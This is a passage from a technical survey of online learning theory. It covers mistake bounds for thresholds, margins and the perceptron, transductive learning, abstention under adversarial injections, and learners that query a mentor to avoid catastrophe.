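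If a system is allowed to refuse everything, one-sided reporters will find no fault with it when it does, so a lack of complaints is not evidence that it avoids needless refusals.

A similar asymmetry exists in the online game when the learner sees the correct label only after predicting yes. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Apple Tasting* that, on realizable data, the best possible expected number of mistakes over T rounds of this game is bounded, of order √T, or of order T, depending on the class. The √T rate doesn't occur when the learner sees every label.

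With singletons, for example, a learner that always predicts no receives no information. Over a million rounds, it could instead predict yes at random once in every 1,000 rounds. It would then make about 1,000 wrong yes predictions and, on average, miss up to about 1,000 correct ones before identifying the target, compared with a single mistake when it sees every label. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order of the inputs. For some classes, this adds a fourth possibility, that the number of mistakes grows without limit but no faster than a logarithm.

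### The cost of finding the next threshold failure

A count of counterexamples doesn't include the work of finding them. For thresholds on [0,1], this work grows quickly if the search is random. Suppose the learner publishes the midpoint of the interval of cut-offs that fit every counterexample so far. Testers draw inputs uniformly from [0,1] until the published cut-off misclassifies one. They report only that failure, and the learner publishes a new midpoint.

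As under the median rule, each counterexample at least halves the interval, and the next one must fall in a stretch no longer than half of what remains. For the kth counterexample, that stretch has length at most 2^−k, so finding it takes on average at least

2^k random tries.

The twentieth counterexample takes at least 1,048,576 random tries on average, and the first twenty take about 2.1 million in total. An adversary that knows the target and can choose any input needs one try for each, however often the developer repairs the system. A σ-smooth tester falls in between. Its chance of finding a counterexample on each try is at most 1/σ times that of a random tester, so it needs at least σ·2^k tries on average to find the kth.

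| Failure | Uniform tries, at least | σ-smooth tries for σ = 0.001, at least | Precisely aimed tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| 15th | 32,768 | 33 | 1 |
| 20th | 1,048,576 | 1,049 | 1 |

The uniform column restates the earlier logarithmic bound in terms of the number of tries each failure takes. If the guaranteed minimum at least doubles with each failure, T tries produce only about log₂ T failures.

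Braverman and colleagues propose a related measure for classes with infinite Littlestone dimension. They suggest counting the rounds until n random tries are likely to find no counterexample, because if the first counterexample appears only after n tries, the error rate is probably around 1/n. For thresholds, the midpoint calculation shows that the chance of finding the kth counterexample within n tries is at most n·2^−k, which is below 1% for a million tries and k = 27.

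Error rates can also fall quickly in richer classes. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, study random counterexamples from a distribution the learner does not know. For a class of VC dimension d, their learner reaches error rate ε after order d·log⁹(1/ε) counterexamples, while ordinary random examples can require order d/ε. The learner combines many rules by a modified majority vote, so it does not stay within the class.

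With constants set to one and logarithms to base 2, the new bound is smaller only when ε is below about 4 × 10^−16. Głuch and Urbanke did not try to optimize the exponent, and they believe the true answer is of order d·log(1/ε). They also point out that finding a single error by drawing ordinary examples takes about 1/ε draws. Someone has to do this search, but the learner's count of counterexamples does not include it.

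### Search effort as a test

These calculations suggest a way to tell a random search from an aimed one. After each repair, the same testers would search again by the same method and record how many tries they need to find the next failure. If the number of tries keeps growing, the remaining failures are becoming rare under that method. If it stays flat, either the testers can aim at whatever failures remain, or the repairs are not removing much. This test is an inference from the mathematics above, and none of these papers proposes or evaluates it.

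A smooth tester may differ from an adversary with perfect aim only over a long series of repairs. With σ = 0.001, it may find each of the first ten threshold failures in one try, as the adversary would. If one try in 1,000 is precisely aimed and the rest are uniform, the number of tries needed to find each failure rises at first and then levels off at about 1,000.

The next failure can also take fewer tries to find after a sound repair. Suppose the target cut-off is 0.501 and the learner's first rule is 0.5. This rule errs on only one input in 1,000, so finding a failure takes about 1,000 tries. A counterexample at 0.5005 shows the learner that the cut-off is higher, and it publishes 0.75025. The new rule errs on about a quarter of all inputs, so the next failure takes about four tries. The guarantee of 2^k sets a lower limit on the average number of tries for the kth failure, but it does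 not imply that each failure takes more tries than the last.

Search times also vary by chance. If the error rate is low and a repair changes nothing, the second search still takes at least twice as long as the first in about one case in three, and at least 20 times as long in about one case in 21. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence unless the difference is very large.

Repairs that do not generalize can produce either pattern. If there are 1,000 unrelated faults and a random try hits each with a probability of one in a million, the first failure takes about 1,000 tries. After ten repairs that each remove one fault, the next failure takes about 1,010 more. The number of tries per failure stays nearly constant even though the tries are random.

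If the faults have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and testers find them roughly in that order, the effort needed to find the next fault doubles with each repair, even though the developer patches only one fault at a time. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured a similar exponential rise in the effort per new bug when programs test software with random inputs, without any repairs in between. Rising effort is thus evidence that failures are becoming rarer, but not that the system has learned a general rule.

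The testers may change too. Tired testers try less promising inputs, which raises the count even if the system has not improved. Better pay or better tools can lower the count even after a successful repair. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, a security company's account of its own market, describes how each more capable AI model exposes flaws that earlier tools could not find. Testers also learn from earlier reports. In the threshold game, a tester who has read them can limit the search to the interval that is still open. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in that interval, the typical search takes about four tries, no matter how short the interval is.

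Keeping a copy of the unrepaired system helps separate these causes. If testers search both versions in random order without knowing which is which, fatigue and better tools should affect both counts. A higher count for the repaired version alone suggests that the repair caused the increase. The comparison is harder to interpret when the developer replaces the underlying model between rounds, because old failures may have disappeared and new ones appeared for reasons unrelated to any report.

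Angluin described when a learner that replaces equivalence queries with random tests can stop searching for a counterexample. A rule with an error rate of at least 0.001 has at most a 1% chance of passing 4,603 independent random tries. If the developer tests a series of rules, each rule needs more tries than the last to keep the total risk of accepting a bad one below 1%. About 5,300 tries are enough for the first rule, with 693 added for each rule after that. This guarantee covers only the distribution from which the tries are drawn, and an adversary that chooses its inputs may still find a failure on its first attempt.

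## Inputs kept away from the boundary or taken from a known pool

Smoothing and random search limit the adversary through randomness, so their guarantees hold only on average or with high probability. Two non-random restrictions give thresholds a mistake bound that holds for every allowed sequence of inputs and does not grow with time. One requires every input to be at least a minimum distance from the cut-off, and the other requires every input to come from a list that the learner sees before play.

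### A margin on the line

Suppose every input lies at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the target cut-off. The learner again splits the interval that could still contain the cut-off, initially [0,1], at its midpoint, so each mistake at least halves the interval.

After a mistake, at least one end of the interval is an input, and the target lies inside the interval at a distance of at least γ from that end. The interval therefore never becomes shorter than γ. Since M mistakes leave a length of at most 2^−M,

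M ≤ log₂(1/γ).

With γ = 0.001, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes however long the game lasts, and it doesn't need to know γ. The bound is nearly exact because an adversary can bisect eight times before it runs out of permitted inputs.

Each input that violates the margin raises the mistake bound by only one. Once the interval is no longer than γ, only such an input can fall inside it. So if m inputs violate a margin of 0.001, the learner makes at most 10 + m mistakes.

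Random noise makes a margin likely but not certain. If the inputs are σ-smooth under a uniform base measure, the chance that at least one of T inputs falls within σ/(200T) of the cut-off is at most 1%. Smoothing therefore acts like a margin that shrinks as T grows, which is why the mistake bound for smoothed inputs contains log T.

### The perceptron

For linear classifiers, the classic method is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. Labels are +1 and −1, and the learner keeps a list of weights w, all zero at first. Write w·x for the weighted sum of the features of x. In each round the learner does the following:

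1. It predicts the sign of w·x.
2. If the correct label y differs from the prediction, it replaces w with w + yx.

Suppose no input is longer than R, and some weight vector v of length 1 satisfies y(v·x) ≥ γ in every round. Every input then lies on the correct side of v's boundary, at least γ away from it. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes under these conditions. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof, which comes down to tracking two quantities:

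- Each mistake adds y(v·x) to v·w, which is at least γ. After M mistakes, v·w is at least Mγ.
- Each mistake adds 2y(w·x) + |x|² to the squared length of w. The first term is not positive, because the prediction was wrong, and the second is at most R². After M mistakes, the length of w is at most R√M.

Since v has length 1, v·w cannot exceed the length of w. Hence Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives

M ≤ (R/γ)².

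With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of features. It holds even if the adversary chooses its inputs adaptively, and the learner doesn't need to know R or γ.

This generality comes with a weaker mistake bound when there are few features. For example, a threshold becomes a linear classifier if we add a second feature that always equals 1. The perceptron's bound is then as high as 4/γ², or 4 million mistakes for γ = 0.001, while the midpoint rule makes at most 9.

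Montasser and colleagues describe an alternative whose bound grows only logarithmically with 1/γ. With R = 1 and d features, about (1 + 2/γ)^d weight vectors are enough for every possible target to have one within γ. That vector labels every input as the target does, so halving makes at most about d log₂(1 + 2/γ) mistakes. For ten features and γ = 0.01, this is 76, compared with 10,000 for the perceptron. For a million features, it is about 7.7 million, while the perceptron's bound is still 10,000. Even for ten features, halving would have to keep about 10^23 weight vectors. Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby showed in 2004 that cutting-plane methods, which instead repeatedly cut down a region of possible weights, achieve a bound of the same order.

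The comparison also depends on how the inputs scale. If each of the d features typically has a size of about 1, R is about √d and the perceptron's bound becomes d/γ². Montasser and colleagues argue that this case is more natural in high dimensions, and that the logarithmic bound is then usually better.

### When some inputs break the margin

The perceptron's bound has a version that needs no margin at all. For any weight vector u of length 1, give each input the penalty

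max(0, 1 − y(u·x)/γ).

This is the hinge loss. It is zero for inputs at least γ inside the correct side, 1 for inputs on the boundary, and larger for inputs on the wrong side. If L is the total penalty over the rounds in which the perceptron errs, Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove that it makes at most

(R/γ + √L)²

mistakes. With R/γ = 10 and a total penalty of 100, the limit rises from 100 mistakes to 400. A finite total penalty still gives a finite number of mistakes, but if violations keep arriving, the bound grows with them.

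Two kinds of coin sorted by weight have a margin, because no genuine coin weighs something in between. Whole-number scores have one too if the cut-off falls between two of them. Quantities that vary continuously across the boundary, such as a borrower's income, usually do not. Inputs can also lose the margin when someone deliberately looks for borderline cases, as when a spammer tones down a message until it is only just acceptable. But an attacker who gains only from flagrant violations keeps the margin, because those inputs are far from the correct cut-off, even if the learner's current cut-off misclassifies them.

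### Comparing the learner with stable rules

Montasser and colleagues leave the adversary unrestricted, including its choice of labels, and change the standard of comparison in the regret instead. A rule gets credit for an input only if its answer is also stable around that input. They define stability in three ways:

- **Worst-case perturbations:** the rule gives the correct label to every point within distance γ of the input.
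- **Gaussian noise:** when normally distributed noise of standard deviation s moves the input, the rule gives the correct label with probability above 1/2 + ε/2.
- **Output margin:** the rule outputs a score between −1 and 1, and the score has the correct sign and a size above γ.

For the first definition, let OPT_γ be the smallest number of rounds in which any single rule in the class fails the test. Let N be the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover all possible inputs. For a class of VC dimension d, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most

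OPT_γ + √(T d ln(eN/d)).

For thresholds on [0,1] with γ = 0.001, N is 500. Over a million rounds, the learner makes on average at most about 2,700 more mistakes than the best stable threshold has failures.

The learner replaces each input with the center of a ball that contains it and runs Hedge on all the ways the class can label the N centers. A rule that is correct everywhere within γ of an input is also correct at that center, so one of these labelings errs at most OPT_γ times. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label N points in at most (eN/d)^d ways, which gives the logarithm in the bound.

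This regret bound does not stop an adversary from forcing many mistakes by bisection. Suppose an adversary bisects [0,1] and tosses a coin for each label. After about ten rounds, every later input lies within 0.001 of the target, so the target fails the stability test from then on. A cut-off farther away gives all these later inputs the same label, which is wrong about half the time. OPT_γ is therefore about T/2, and so is the learner's expected number of mistakes.

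If some rule passes the test in every round, OPT_γ is zero and the data have a margin in a sense that applies to any class. The learner's expected number of mistakes is then at most of order d ln(eN/d), which does not depend on T. For the thresholds above, this bound is about 7 with constants set to one. If the best rule fails 100 times, the regret is about 45 instead of 2,700.

The Gaussian version is more lenient, because a rule needs to be right on only a little more than half of the noisy copies. If a rule is right on 56% of the copies of every input, averaging its errors, as in smoothed online learning, gives a benchmark of 440,000 errors over a million rounds, while the Gaussian benchmark with ε = 0.1 is zero. The regret still depends on 1/(sε) only through its logarithm. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, all three definitions agree once their parameters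 match. For example, noise with s = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 corresponds to a distance of about 0.013.

Montasser and colleagues show that the first bound cannot be improved much for general classes. They adapt the lower-bound construction of Haghtalab and colleagues, replacing its intervals with separate balls, so that every rule is stable and the adversary can bisect the row of balls. The third definition requires scores that change only gradually with the input, and a lower bound shows that some condition of this kind is necessary. The best known methods for competing with the output-margin benchmark take time exponential in 1/γ, even for linear classifiers and independent data.

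The guarantee is informative when some rule stays correct under small changes to nearly every input. That is plausible for photographs, since faint noise seldom changes what a picture shows. It is less plausible for text if distance means the number of changed characters, because inserting "not" can reverse the correct answer.

### A list of inputs known in advance

Knowing the list of inputs in advance helps the learner even when inputs lie arbitrarily close to the cut-off. In transductive online learning, the adversary chooses a sequence of n inputs and shows it to the learner before the first round. The learner then predicts the labels one at a time, and the adversary chooses each correct label after the prediction, keeping the data realizable. Shai Ben-David, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour introduced this game in 1995. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran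 and Shafer, 2023) gives the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule but must predict which days will be busy enough to need extra passport officers.

Thresholds can label n different inputs in only n + 1 ways, so the learner can run halving on n + 1 rules. It makes at most

log₂(n + 1)

mistakes, which is 9 for a thousand inputs and 19 for a million. Halving uses only the set of inputs, not their order, and repeated inputs cost nothing extra. A pool of 1,000 inputs therefore guarantees at most 9 mistakes even over a billion rounds.

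An adversary can force this many by listing the inputs of the bisection tree level by level, from the top. On each level, exactly one input lies in the interval that is still open. The adversary contradicts the learner's prediction on that input, and earlier labels determine the labels of the others. Ten levels contain 1,023 inputs and force ten mistakes. If the same inputs arrived from smallest to largest instead, a learner that predicts "no" until its first correction would make only one mistake.

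### Three growth rates

Hanneke and colleagues prove that for every class with two labels, the best possible number of mistakes grows in one of three ways as the list gets longer:

| VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Mistakes on n inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Infinite | n |
| Finite | Infinite | Order log n |
| Finite | Finite | Below a fixed limit |

The optimal mistake bound never grows at a rate between log n and n, such as √n. If the VC dimension is infinite, the adversary lists n points that the class can label in every way and contradicts every prediction, forcing n mistakes. If the VC dimension is d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma leaves at most (en/d)^d labelings, so the halving algorithm makes at most d log₂(en/d) mistakes. For d = 10 and a million inputs, the bound is 180 mistakes. Logarithmic growth is unavoidable when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the class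 then contains threshold patterns of every length.

Thresholds on [0,1] belong in the middle row. They have a mistake bound for any fixed pool, but no single bound holds for pools of every size. If the labels are arbitrary, knowing the pool in advance helps less, and the regret is at least of order √(dn), as for independent data.

### What foresight is worth when the Littlestone dimension is finite

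For some classes of Littlestone dimension d, the list does not improve the mistake bound of d. If such a class can label d points in every possible way, the adversary can list those points and force d mistakes.

The largest possible saving remained unknown for 30 years. Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour found a class for which the list reduces the bound to at most two thirds of d, but nobody could prove a lower bound above order log d for every class. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) showed that the largest possible saving is from d to order √d. The bound is at least of order √d for every class, and for every d some class attains that order.

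The lower bound uses 2^d rules, one for each path through a tree of depth d. At each input on its list, the adversary computes the share of the remaining rules that label it yes. If the share is between ε and 1 − ε, the adversary contradicts the learner's prediction. Otherwise it gives the majority's label, because the minority's label could eliminate nearly every rule and leave too few to force later mistakes. With ε = 2^(−√d/2), each forced mistake divides the number of rules by at most 2^(√d/2), and all the other rounds together at most halve it. Reducing 2^d rules to one therefore takes about 2√d forced mistakes.

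The list must be short enough for this calculation, yet contain the inputs that single out one rule, whatever the learner predicts. Chase and colleagues build it by simulating every game with at most √d/10 forced mistakes. Any such game would end with a single rule, which the calculation rules out, so the adversary must force more than √d/10 mistakes. For d = 10,000, the adversary can force at least 11 mistakes with a list of about 20 million inputs. They also prove that whenever an adversary can force M mistakes, 2^M − 1 well-chosen inputs are enough, so 2,047 of the 20 million would be enough here.

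The class with the largest saving also has one rule for each path. On its own path, a rule gives the labels that define the path. Everywhere else its labels are random, and each is "yes" with probability only 2^(−√d). In the ordinary game, the adversary presents only inputs on the path and forces d mistakes. In the transductive game, it must write the list before the path is settled, so a long list contains many inputs off the path. Their labels are easy to guess because almost all are "no", but each reveals a little about which rule is the target.

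Chase and colleagues compare two ways of writing a number between 0 and 63. Someone guessing its six binary digits one at a time can be wrong six times. If the number is instead written as a row of 64 digits, with a single 1 in the position corresponding to the number, someone who always guesses 0 is wrong at most once but learns just as much.

The probability of "yes" must be neither too high nor too low. If it is 2^−k, the adversary can force about d/k mistakes using the random labels and about k using the path, ignoring constant factors. For d = 10,000, these add up to 1,010 at k = 10 and at k = 1,000, but only 200 at k = √d = 100. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve a bound of order √d is still open.

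The learner makes fewer mistakes because it knows the list of inputs in advance, not because the adversary commits to the list early. An adversary that fixes the list but reveals the inputs one at a time is only oblivious, and can still force d mistakes on a deterministic learner.

### When the list is wrong

An isolated input that is missing from the list adds few mistakes. For thresholds, the learner can ignore such inputs when it updates, and it then makes at most log₂(n + 1) mistakes on the listed inputs and at most one on each unlisted input.

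A forecast that has to change completely is more costly. Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Online Classification with Predictions*, study a learner with access to a forecaster, which predicts all the remaining inputs and may revise its prediction whenever the next input differs from it. The simplest of their learners starts a new transductive game after each forecasting error. With F errors in T rounds and a class of VC dimension d, their combined method makes at most order

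d(F + 1) log₂(T/(F + 1)) + log₂ T

mistakes. For thresholds, they construct a forecaster and inputs that force at least ½(F + 1) log₂(T/(F + 1)) mistakes in expectation. Over a million rounds, that is about 83 mistakes with 9 forecasting errors and about 5,000 with 999. Each new forecast can bring a fresh set of inputs inside the interval that is still open, and the adversary can bisect again. Raman and Tewari also note that counting every inexact forecast as an error may be unrealistic for continuous quantities such as temperature.

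A known pool is realistic for a backlog of scans awaiting diagnosis or a fixed register of customers. It is less realistic for a service where people write their own messages, although the pool can be enormous because the mistake bound grows only logarithmically with its size. For example, the pool of all 100-character strings made from the letters a to z and the space contains 27^100 strings. For thresholds under any ordering the learner knows, it can guarantee at most 475 mistakes on this pool. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, however, the halving bound on the same pool is about 457 million.

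## Learners that may abstain or ask for help

In the games so far, the learner had to answer yes or no to every input. Some learners may instead abstain or ask for help, as an unsure doctor can refer a patient to a specialist. A learner that is not penalized for abstaining on inputs an adversary chose can learn thresholds without making any mistakes. A learner that can ask a mentor for the answer can become nearly as safe as the mentor, even when one mistake may be fatal, but only under a strong assumption about similar inputs.

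### Free abstentions on inserted inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting that mixes random inputs with inputs chosen by an adversary. Before play, the adversary fixes a target and a distribution. In each round, it either allows a "clean" input to be drawn from that distribution or inserts one of its own, and it must choose before seeing the draw. It may insert any number of inputs, but the target determines their labels. The learner answers yes or no, or abstains, and then sees the correct label, but it never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted.

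A wrong answer counts as a mistake on any input. An abstention counts only if the input was clean, in which case it is a false abstention.

For thresholds, the learner answers only when every cut-off that fits the past labels gives the same answer, and abstains in the open interval, where they disagree. It therefore never makes a mistake. As in the earlier calculation with uniform inputs, a clean input can fall in the open interval only if it is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier clean input on its side. For the nth clean input, the chance of this is at most 2/n. Inserted inputs can only shrink the interval, so they don't weaken this bound. Over a million clean inputs, the expected number of false abstentions is at most about 28.

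The argument also covers adaptive adversaries and learners that do not know the distribution. In the earlier setting, an adversary that chose one input in 1,000 could force at least 500 mistakes in a million rounds. Here it forces none, although the learner may abstain on all 1,000 inputs the adversary chose. Against pure bisection, the learner abstains in every round without penalty.

Whether those abstentions are free depends on the application. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch to start work early. If it abstains, it waits, as a processor that never guesses would. A medical referral, by contrast, takes up a specialist's time whether or not an attacker inserted the case, so an attacker could swamp the specialists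 with inserted cases.

### Accepting a few mistakes

A learner that answers only when it is certain fails for many simple classes. Suppose each rule labels one interval of the line "yes" and everything else "no", and every label so far is "no". A tiny interval around almost any new input would fit these labels, so the learner would abstain forever.

Goel and colleagues' remedy is a learner that answers when the nearest labeled inputs on both sides have the same label, and abstains otherwise. It treats the ends of the line as labeled "no". If the target has m intervals, its label changes at most 2m times along the line. Each mistake reveals two of these changes, so the learner makes at most m mistakes. The expected number of false abstentions is of order m log T.

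For general classes, suppose first that the learner knows the clean distribution. Let V be the set of remaining rules and ρ_k(V) the probability that V can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way, so ρ_1(V) is the probability that a clean input is still undecided. The learner of Goel and colleagues works with one value of k at a time, starting from the VC dimension d. It makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and at most 6d expected false abstentions.

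They conjectured that d could replace d², and in November 2026 Blanchard and colleagues proved it by combining all the levels in one sum:

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ_1(V) + β²ρ_2(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V).

For each input, the learner computes Θ separately for the remaining rules that say yes and for those that say no. If both values exceed three quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value. After a mistake, only the group with the smaller value remains, so Θ falls to at most three quarters of what it was. It starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never drops below 1, which gives

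mistakes ≤ d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

The expected number of false abstentions over T rounds is at most 2T/β. If both groups can label the same k inputs in every way, then V can label those k inputs and the new one in every way. The two groups' values of Θ therefore add up to at most Θ(V) plus a term for these enlarged sets. When the new input is clean, this term averages at most Θ(V)/β, because sets with one more input carry β times the weight in Θ. The learner abstains only if the term exceeds Θ(V)/2, which happens with probability at most 2/β on a clean input. Summing over the T rounds gives the bound.

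With d = 10, a million rounds and β = T, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, in expectation, at most two false abstentions. The mistake limit holds for every sequence of inputs, but keeping false abstentions this rare in longer games requires a mistake limit that grows with log T.

For thresholds with uniform clean inputs, Θ is 1 plus β times the length of the open interval. With β = 1,000,000, the learner predicts as the median rule does until the interval is shorter than one millionth, and it can abstain only after that. It makes at most 22 mistakes, and its expected number of false abstentions in a million rounds is less than one. The learner that answers only when the label is certain makes no mistakes, but its expected number of false abstentions may be 28.

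### When the clean distribution is unknown

A learner that does not know the distribution might try to estimate ρ_1 by the fraction of past inputs whose labels the other past examples do not determine. An adversary can ruin this estimate by inserting many copies of one input. Each copy determines the label of the others, so the fraction falls toward zero even though the learner has learned nothing new.

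Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a learner that doesn't know the distribution unavoidably does worse, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. In their class, each rule labels the points on one path down a tree as positive. Suppose a game has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds each. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from 1,000 children of the last point reached on the path, and one of these children continues the path. The adversary secretly picks one block to be clean and inserts the inputs in all the others.

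The blocks look alike, so each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. If the learner answers on an unseen child, it errs with probability at least 1 in 1,000 until the child on the path turns up. Whatever the learner does, its mistakes and false abstentions add up to several hundred, and in general to order √T. If it knew the clean distribution, it could tell which block was clean and abstain freely in the rest. Thresholds also have VC dimension 1 but avoid this order √T total, so the VC dimension alone does not determine how much not knowing the clean distribution matters.

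Goel and colleagues had already achieved an error of order √(T log T) for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-parallel boxes with a fixed number of features. A thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrects parts of their argument and adds a threshold learner that tolerates random label errors when the distribution is known. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. Against oblivious adversaries, its learner has a combined error of order T^(3/4), ignoring factors of d and log T.

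Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off against oblivious adversaries. For any α in [0, 1), a learner can keep its mistakes to order T^α and its expected false abstentions to order dT^(1−α), and for some classes no learner does better. Balancing the two gives a total of order √(dT).

The learner counts the sets of past inputs for which every labelling is consistent with the rest of the history, with a weight of about β for each input in a set. It does not divide the count by the number of inputs, so repeated inputs do not dilute it. A new input raises the weighted count by a factor of at most about 1 + β, while a mistake cuts it by a quarter. The fraction of rounds with mistakes is therefore at most of order β, which for β = 0.001 gives a limit of about 6,900 mistakes in a million rounds.

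Adaptive adversaries are harder because they can choose insertions in response to the clean draws. The known guarantees need additional structure, which linear classifiers have. For linear classifiers with p features over T rounds, the bound contains a term p⁵(ln T)⁵, which is about 16 million for two features and a million rounds. Yu and Blanchard asked whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive adversaries, and the question is still open.

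### One fatal mistake

A slowly growing number of mistakes is reassuring only if the learner survives each one. Against a smoothed adversary, the median rule makes fewer than 31 mistakes in a million rounds, an error rate of about 0.003%. But if each mistake had a 10% chance of being fatal, a learner that made 31 would have only about a 4% chance of surviving.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the count of mistakes with the probability of survival. They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, including a serious medical error or a vehicle crash. Let μ_t(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t when the learner takes action y on input x, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving the whole game is the product

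μ_1(x_1, y_1) · μ_2(x_2, y_2) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T).

A 99.9999% chance of surviving each round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds. The total risk must therefore fall to zero, not just the average risk per round.

Without help, a learner can find out that an untried action is fatal only by trying it. In this model, the learner may query a mentor who follows a fixed rule from a known class. The mentor shows which action the rule picks for the current input, and the learner takes it. The learner never observes the survival probabilities. Regret here means the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's. The aim is for both the regret and the fraction of rounds in which the learner queries to approach zero as T grows.

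To use the mentor's past answers, the learner needs some link between inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action on x, then

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for all inputs x and x′. With L = 1, copying the mentor's answer from an input 0.001 away lowers the chance of survival in that round by at most 0.001.

### Why a mentor and similar inputs are not enough

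Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, any learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the mentor's rule is unrestricted and the learner's share of queries goes to zero. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1] and the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

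The proof divides [0,1] into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, which satisfies local generalization. A query in one section reveals nothing about the others.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 queries, L = 1 and 31,600 sections. The learner never queries at least 96.8% of the sections, and in those it is wrong about half the time. It makes about 484,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of only 0.000008, and survives with a probability of about 2%. The number of sections has to be moderate, because with far more the mistakes would add up to too little risk, and with far fewer the learner could query every section.

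### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

The construction needs classes of ever larger VC dimension. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's rule comes from a class of finite Littlestone dimension, or from a class of finite VC dimension with σ-smooth inputs. For two actions and inputs with n features, their algorithm runs Hedge on a finite set of stand-ins for the class and does the following in each round:

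1. With probability 1/√(εT), it queries the mentor and updates the weights of the stand-ins.
2. Otherwise, Hedge picks a stand-in, which proposes an action.
3. If the mentor has already chosen that action on a stored input within distance ε^(1/n), the learner takes it.
4. If not, the learner queries the mentor and stores the input with the answer.

Hedge limits how often the proposed action is wrong, and the distance check limits the harm from each wrong action to L · ε^(1/n). The difference between two products of probabilities is at most the sum of the differences in each round, if every term of the first product is at least as large as its counterpart in the second. The regret is therefore at most the number of mistakes times L · ε^(1/n).

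With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), the expected regret is of order

(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

and the expected number of queries is of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ),

where d is the relevant dimension and D is the largest distance between two inputs. For classes of finite Littlestone dimension, the inputs can be fully adversarial and σ drops out.

With one feature and a million rounds, ε is 0.0001 and the learner makes a random query in one round out of ten. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each lowering survival by at most 0.0001, for a total of at most 0.01. The theorem allows the number of mistakes to grow as T^(1/3), but the harm from each one falls as T^(−2/3).

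More features quickly weaken the guarantee. The table gives the powers of T for a million rounds, without the other factors.

| Features | Loss of survival | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten features, and with d, L, σ and the hidden constant all set to one, the regret bound, including its logarithm, falls below 1 only after more than 10^41 rounds. The theorem proves that both quantities go to zero, but it does not guarantee that a system with many features is safe.

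### Thresholds against the bisecting adversary

Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for thresholds on [0,1] that needs no smoothing. It divides the line into g equal buckets, queries the mentor on the first input in each, and repeats that answer for later inputs in the same bucket. After a bucket has received T/g inputs, the algorithm splits it in half and queries again in each half.

Only a bucket that contains the cut-off can produce mistakes. It produces at most T/g of them before it splits, each with a risk of at most L/g. The next bucket around the cut-off is half as wide, so the limit on the risk also halves. The total loss of survival is at most

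L · (T/g) · (1/g) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g².

With a million rounds, L = 1 and g = 20,000, the learner loses at most 0.005 and makes at most 100,000 queries. A bisecting adversary can still cause many mistakes, but its inputs get closer and closer to the cut-off, where local generalization keeps the loss from a wrong answer close to zero. A learner that queries on every input in the open interval would make no mistakes, but the adversary could make it query in every round.

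### How much depends on the two assumptions

Without local generalization, the guarantee fails even for a class of VC dimension 2. Suppose any departure from the mentor's answer is fatal, the inputs are uniform on [0,1], and the mentor says yes only in one of 31,600 equal intervals. With 1,000 queries, a learner has at most about a 3% chance of finding that interval. About 32 of a million inputs fall in it, so a learner that hasn't found it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake.

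Some classes don't need the assumption when the inputs are benign enough. For thresholds with independent inputs, the learner can query the mentor whenever Goel and colleagues' learner would abstain. It then makes no mistakes, and its expected number of queries over a million rounds is at most about 28.

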